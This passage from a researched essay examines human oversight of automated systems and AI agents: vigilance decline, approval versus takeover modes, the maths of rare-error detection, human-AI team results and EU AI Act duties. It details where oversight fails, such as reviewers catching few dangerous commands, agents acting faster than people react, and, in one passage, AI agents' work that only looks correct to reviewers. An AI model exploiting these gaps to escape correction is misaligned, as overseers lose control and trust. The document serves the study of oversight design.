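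One group watched for hazards during the drive and had no other task. A second group was also asked eight simple general questions, spread over the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third was asked eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour. The group asked general questions detected 98.0 percent of the 68 hazards, missing between one and two on average. The other two groups each detected 94.5 percent, missing nearly four. False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups.

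The general questions probably gave people a short break from a dull task. The road questions may have done the same, but answering them required people to look at the roadside and away from the oncoming cars. Mishler and Chen conclude that boredom and exhaustion both contribute to the vigilance decrement. Neither kind of question stopped people's responses from slowing, and average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive.

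The improvement is small, and the test was easier than real driving. No question coincided with a hazard, so the experiment can't show what happens when a driver is thinking about an answer as the car heads for an obstacle. Participants also sat at a computer and never had to steer. Mishler and Chen cite other studies in which continuous tasks that loaded people's memory made vigilance worse, so the questions should probably be rare, short and spoken. The questions suit takeover mode when the operator has to watch constantly. They don't disturb the machine, unlike the extra commands that Hart's drone operators gave to pass the time.

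### Showing what the automation is doing

Better displays should help an operator notice and understand a fault. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this idea, which engineers call transparency, with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two experiments, new displays showed what small automatic devices, such as temperature controllers and interlocks, were doing. The crews seemed to perform better with these displays. In a third, dedicated displays showed the activity of a computer that carried out operating procedures, but the benefit did not recur.

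One possible explanation is that a display can easily show everything a small device is doing, such as whether an interlock is blocking a valve. When a computer works through a procedure, the display may show the current step clearly without helping the crew judge whether that step is right. This remains a guess because the experiments also differed in other ways, but Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that transparency works for automation that acts as an agent.

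Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes a more encouraging result with advisory automation. Fitri Trapsilawati tested 48 people with air traffic control experience. A computer recommended ways to keep two aircraft apart, and participants could accept or reject each recommendation. After a series of good recommendations, the computer gave one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of a third. Controllers normally see traffic only from above, which doesn't show how aircraft climb and descend. Half the participants also had a side view that showed this, and they handled the bad recommendation much better. The side view also helped slightly in routine work.

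This display gave the controllers evidence about the aircraft, which they could compare with the advice. But when an AI agent explains its own action, the same error can affect both the action and the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues add that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. The richest interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise increased deference more than it improved judgement. In the chemical plant, a graph of the water flow beside the proposal to cut the feed would therefore probably be more useful than a paragraph giving the computer's reasons for it.

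### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees the machine's answer first tends to base her own answer on it. Designers can prevent this by having her record her answer before the advice appears. Unlike a log of approvals, this record also lets an investigator see later whether she had formed her own view.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI advice with 199 people who made decisions about food with a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that displayed the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that follows its customers' preferences may remove them.

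Two AI experiments from 2026 suggest a further drawback. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that people who answered before seeing the advice tended to reject it even when it was good. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, hiding the model's answer did not improve results over working without help.

A simple calculation shows why rejecting wrong advice isn't enough. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the operator is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the computer is wrong in 5 percent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they would disagree 140 times. These disagreements would include 45 of the computer's 50 errors, but the operator would be wrong in the other 95. By deciding first, she learns which cases to recheck, but she still needs evidence to settle them. If she always kept her own answer, she would make more errors than the computer alone.

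Overseers in advisory mode can stay alert by first writing down what they would do themselves, but this takes time. A programmer can't do it for each of an agent's hundred commands, but she could do it for the few that are hard to undo, or for the plan at the start.

### Letting the machine criticise the person

In a critiquing system, the person does the work and the machine comments when it detects a mistake. She has to examine the evidence to produce an answer, so she can't accept a proposal without thinking.

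Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested a critiquing system in 1999 with medical technologists, who have to identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. The technologists marked their conclusions on the screen as they worked, and the software warned them when a step was missing or inconsistent with the test results. Those who used it made no wrong identifications in the cases its rules covered, while those without it made many. It also seemed to help in a case its rules did not fully cover. The experiment compared using the critic with working unaided, so it doesn't show how a critic compares with an adviser.

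Collision warnings work similarly, since the car alerts the driver only to danger. Critics suit advisory mode and are most attractive where people already do the job well, but they save little labour. A coding agent that only commented on code would leave the programmer to write all of it, which is not why people buy one.

A system that checks an operator's work can also weaken the operator's own effort. In the Polish colonoscopy study, an AI that only marked growths may have made doctors search less carefully themselves. Operators who expect the machine to flag problems may assume that no alert means nothing is wrong, as Skitka's students did when their computer failed to announce an event.

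### Shorter watches and a second checker

The simplest way to keep overseers alert is to relieve them before they tire. Mackworth's observers recovered completely after half an hour's rest. European rules normally let airport screeners examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes without them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study at airport checkpoints in which detection under high workload dropped by 2 percent after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on.

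Short watches work well for screening bags, because each bag can be judged on its own. They work less well for a reactor, where the operator needs to know what has happened in the last hour. If Bainbridge's operators, who came in early to get a feel for the process, had changed places every 20 minutes, they would have spent much of each watch catching up. Takeover mode therefore needs longer watches or an overlap between them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, including between versions of a task with and without AI, but they do not test this.

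Adding a second checker reduces missed errors less if both people tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when they look at the same screen. If each misses 20 percent of errors, both will miss the same error 4 percent of the time if their misses are independent, but 12 percent of the time if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there.

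In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss an event that the computer had not announced or to follow a wrong instruction. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

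A person and a machine don't fail independently. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5 percent of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the two had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. They probably blocked fewer because some commands looked harmless to both.

A second checker is most useful if she works from different evidence and doesn't know what the first one decided. In a chemical plant, one operator could read the computer's diagnosis while another inspected a pump. This fits advisory mode, where the action can wait for both answers, but there is no time to compare them in a car that is about to hit something.

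The table separates the remedies with some evidence from AI systems in 2025 or 2026 from those whose evidence comes only from older technology:

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost | Suitable mode | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of manual control | People detected more failures afterwards | Less accurate work meanwhile, risk of mode confusion | Takeover | Older automation only |
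| Failures in training | 18% overlooked the first missed alarm, instead of 80%, but wrong diagnoses still misled them | Training time, probably with refreshers | Both | Older automation only |
| Planted faults | People should become readier to report a fault | More false alarms | Advisory | Visual search and baggage screening; AI agents in 2026, but only to measure attention |
| Short spoken questions | 98.0% of hazards detected, instead of 94.5%, but no faster | Possible distraction at a bad moment | Takeover, with constant watching | Simulated driving only |
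| Displays of the automation's work | Helped with small devices and one advice tool, but not with automated procedures | More to read, and perhaps more misplaced trust | Both | Older automation; AI in 2026, with little benefit |
| Deciding first | People follow less wrong advice | Time, and good advice rejected | Advisory | Simulated AI in 2021; related AI tests in 2026 |
| Machine as critic | Fewer wrong identifications in blood tests | The person still does the work | Advisory | Older automation only |
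| Shorter watches | Avoid a decline that can begin within ten minutes | Lost awareness at each handover | Both, with an overlap in takeover mode | Older technology only |
| Second checker | Little or none if both rely on the same aid | Extra labour | Advisory | Older automation; an AI check in 2026 |

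## Which arrangement works when the AI is rarely wrong?

Most of these remedies aim to keep the overseer alert. But even a perfectly alert overseer will miss most errors if errors are rare enough, because she should then require stronger evidence before rejecting a proposal.

### Why a sensible overseer misses rare errors

Suppose the reactor's operator reviews the computer's proposals, and a share p of them are wrong. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, Gawron's formula for the best criterion reduces to β = (1 − p)/p. With the two bell curves from the earlier example, the logarithm of β equals d′ times c, so her best criterion and the hit rate it produces are

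c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For an operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, the results are:

| Wrong proposals | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion (c) | Errors she catches | Right proposals she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Equal | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
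| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% |

The operator is equally good at telling right proposals from wrong ones in every row. As the computer improves, the number of errors that get through falls from about 54 to one in 1,000 proposals, but almost all of this improvement comes from the computer. If the computer makes one error in 1,000 proposals, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct proposal, she would stop one error in about 140,000 proposals. She would need a sensitivity of about 3.7 to catch even half of the errors at that error rate.

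If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should be much more willing to object. Her hit rate then recovers to 44 percent, but she rejects about 36 correct proposals for every error she catches. Her employer has to accept the resulting delays, or she will learn to stop objecting.

Gawron lists several objections to the theory, including that people don't always act rationally and that the evidence may not fit on a single scale. Assumptions about such things affect the exact percentages, especially when errors are very rare, but not the direction of the effect.

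### Rare targets in experiments

People become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a task in which 1 to 30 percent of the displays contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was higher by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices.

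The true effect may be smaller, because small studies had more extreme results than large ones. Caruso and colleagues also found few experiments in which targets appeared less than 1 percent of the time, so evidence is scarcest for the error rates we expect from very good AI.

The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthened their expectation that the next display would be empty too. A programmer whose approvals keep turning out well gets similar feedback.

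*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Pairing searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly both failed. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

A newer experiment suggests a different cause, mind-wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for some people and 50 percent for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and once the analysis included mind-wandering, the rarity of the targets added little to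 its predictions.

Dewis and colleagues still think rarity also has some direct effect. They gave no feedback, which may have kept the shift in criterion small, so their result and the meta-analysis could both be right. If so, real overseers may have both problems, and the calculation overestimates how well they would do because it assumes full attention.

Adding reviewers doesn't reliably solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in one condition where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. In such a group, a majority vote misses more than the individuals do. If each of seven people independently misses 60 percent of errors, the majority will miss 71 percent.

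### Refusing beforehand or stopping in time

An overseer in approval mode has to recognise a harmful action before it happens. In takeover mode she may have more evidence, because she can see what the action does, but she may see it too late. Approval therefore stops more harm if

A > T × R

A is the share of harmful actions the operator refuses when the AI needs her approval to act. T is the share she notices when the AI acts on its own, and R is the chance that she can still stop or undo an action after noticing it.

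An AI agent might damage a program's files in a project that keeps every earlier version, or it might email customers' records to the wrong company. The table sets A at 14 percent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. The values of T and R are assumptions.

| | Damaged files | Misdirected email |
|---|---|---|
| Refused under approval (A) | 14% | 14% |
| Noticed under takeover (T, assumed) | 50% | 50% |
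| Still possible to stop or undo (R, assumed) | 95% | 5% |
| Harm stopped under approval | 14% | 14% |
| Harm stopped under takeover | 47.5% | 2.5% |

With these values for A and T, the two modes work equally well when R is 28 percent. Takeover is better for the files, and approval is better for the email. But approval would still let 86 percent of the misdirected emails through, so the company would also need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the person, such as software that blocks customer records from leaving.

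Approval can also lose its advantage as errors become rarer. If the person refused only 0.7 percent of harmful emails, the same share of errors caught by the operator who faces one error in 1,000, takeover would stop slightly more of them, though neither mode would stop many.

Designers can change R more easily than they can change people's attention. An email program that holds each message for ten minutes gives the overseer time to cancel it, and a backup lets her restore a deleted file. The inequality leaves out delays and needless refusals, which count against approval, and assumes that she answers every request.

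### Speed, volume and work the overseer can't judge

Faster AI mainly hurts takeover mode, because it reduces R. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that systems of many agents may overwhelm oversight before people can intervene. If an agent takes ten actions a second and its user needs five seconds to react, it will take 50 more actions before she stops it. Under approval, the agent would have to wait for her. The delay itself is harmless while approval is on, but she would lose the benefit of the agent's speed and might switch approval off to regain it.

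A larger volume of work is mainly a problem for approval mode, because the operator must respond to every request. At ten seconds each, 2,000 requests a day would take more than five and a half hours. In takeover mode she can look at summaries or samples, though she will notice a smaller share of the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Companies that kept this practice while giving agents tasks of several hundred steps would need far more of their reviewers' time.

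Better accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of human review much. *READY or Not* (2026) treats review as a limited budget and measures how much a system needs to become reliable enough. In one comparison, two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone, but people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach the same target of 76 percent reliability.

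The third problem arises when the overseer can't judge the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents that do safety research. The agents' mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know how to spot, and training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people. Both would lower the reviewer's sensitivity. Under the conditions in the last row of the first table, a fall in sensitivity from 2 to 1 would cut the share of errors the reviewer catches from 44 percent to about 4 percent.

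An operator's lack of expertise hurts approval more than it hurts monitoring when errors have visible effects. A manager who can't read a database command can't tell whether to approve it, but she will notice if the company's website goes down. If an error has no visible effects, as with a subtle flaw in a research result, she is no more likely to catch it by watching the agent than by reviewing its work for approval.

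### Can a person make a good machine worse?

A reviewer who rejects too many right actions can do more harm than the errors she prevents. She improves the result only if

H / F > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

H is the reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong actions she rejects, and F is her false-alarm rate, the share of right actions she rejects. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 times and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, her review helps only if she is more than 999 times as likely to reject a wrong action as a right one. The rough figures for Claude Code suggested that people were only about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one. At this error rate, reviewers like them would help only if a miss were more than about 220 times as bad as a false alarm.

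Experiments suggest that advisory mode tends to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger than the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. On average, the combination was worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It was 0.46 better where the person was stronger, but 0.54 worse where the AI was stronger. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mostly about advisory mode.

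In one of these experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. When people in the same experiment classified pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

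Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, but this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

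AI assistance also seems to help least when the AI is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on difficult questions that the model answered correctly. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

Still, adding a person who is less accurate than the AI doesn't always make the result worse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered slightly more than a third of quiz questions correctly on their own reached 81.7 percent in teams with AI. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have scored only about 75 percent. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Working alone,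 they did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they caught most of its mistakes and did better than it on most requirements.

Averages can also hide what a person contributes. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With AI help, they usually did no better than the AI at marking individual awakenings. But when they used the AI for quality control, they often did better on the total counts that matter to doctors. According to the paper, people should also stay involved because they cope better with unusual cases and because someone should be accountable.

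The argument from unusual cases is strongest for catastrophes, because the meta-analyses measure typical performance, which a very rare disaster would hardly affect. By the inequality above, if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, using any reviewer who beats chance is better than letting the machine act unchecked. But refusing every such action would then also be better than allowing every one, so a company should consider forbidding the action before it relies on a weak reviewer.

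The argument from accountability is also limited, because it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for an action she had no real chance to understand or prevent.

### What makes oversight meaningful?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "meaningful" and "effective" oversight to mean the same thing, and judge it by whether it reduces risk. They argue that an overseer must meet four conditions:

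1. Causal power. She can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
2. Epistemic access. She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
3. Self-control. She can decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles in a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
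4. Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who also has to check an AI system for unfairness may have a conflicting goal, such as inviting only the candidates who look strongest.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation. In this account, a person who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so someone who approves a command she can't understand doesn't make the decision accountable.

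An overseer who must approve each action has causal power over it, but often lacks the knowledge to use that power. In takeover mode, she may know more once the effects appear, but she loses causal power if she can no longer stop or undo them. Self-control is a problem in both modes because attention fades.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns similar ideas into law. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that allows human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, which Sterz and colleagues compare with their conditions:

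| The overseer must be able to | Matching condition |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power and self-control |

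Fitting intentions have no direct equivalent in the law, which regulates what people do more than why they do it. Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list as uneven, because it names a stop button but leaves "understand" vague and doesn't mention the system's inputs. These duties apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so courts will have to decide what is enough in each case.

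The list is neutral between advisory and takeover modes, since it includes both the power to disregard an output, which suits a system that advises, and the power to stop the system, which suits one that acts. It also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. A stop button could satisfy the last item even if it couldn't undo an email the system had already sent.

The item on automation bias also requires little more than awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support this criticism, since Manzey's students knew that their aid could be wrong and many still followed it.

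The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

### Autonomy by degrees

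Some organisations now choose the oversight mode according to the action. In May 2026, researchers, officials and AI companies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. They concluded that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommended human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Developers could relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, an approach the participants called graduated autonomy.

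Singapore's technology regulator advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything beyond the limits the user has set. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

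Other schemes vary how strongly people or software respond when an agent misbehaves. IBM's AGENTSAFE first slows the agent's use of its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo them together, which would increase R.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions fits the inequality. Operator's rule about email is less convincing because it relies on the user to stay vigilant during actions she may not be able to undo.

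It is also hard to show that an agent is reliable enough to be given more freedom. If it makes no errors in n actions, we can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/n, so 3,000 actions without an error suggest a rate below one in 1,000. But this assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 14 percent, the same record is compatible with an error rate of about one in 140. The record is also weak evidence about actions the agent has rarely taken, such as large payments, and about the next version of the model. Before relaxing approval requirements, a company should have experts thoroughly check a random sample of each kind of action.
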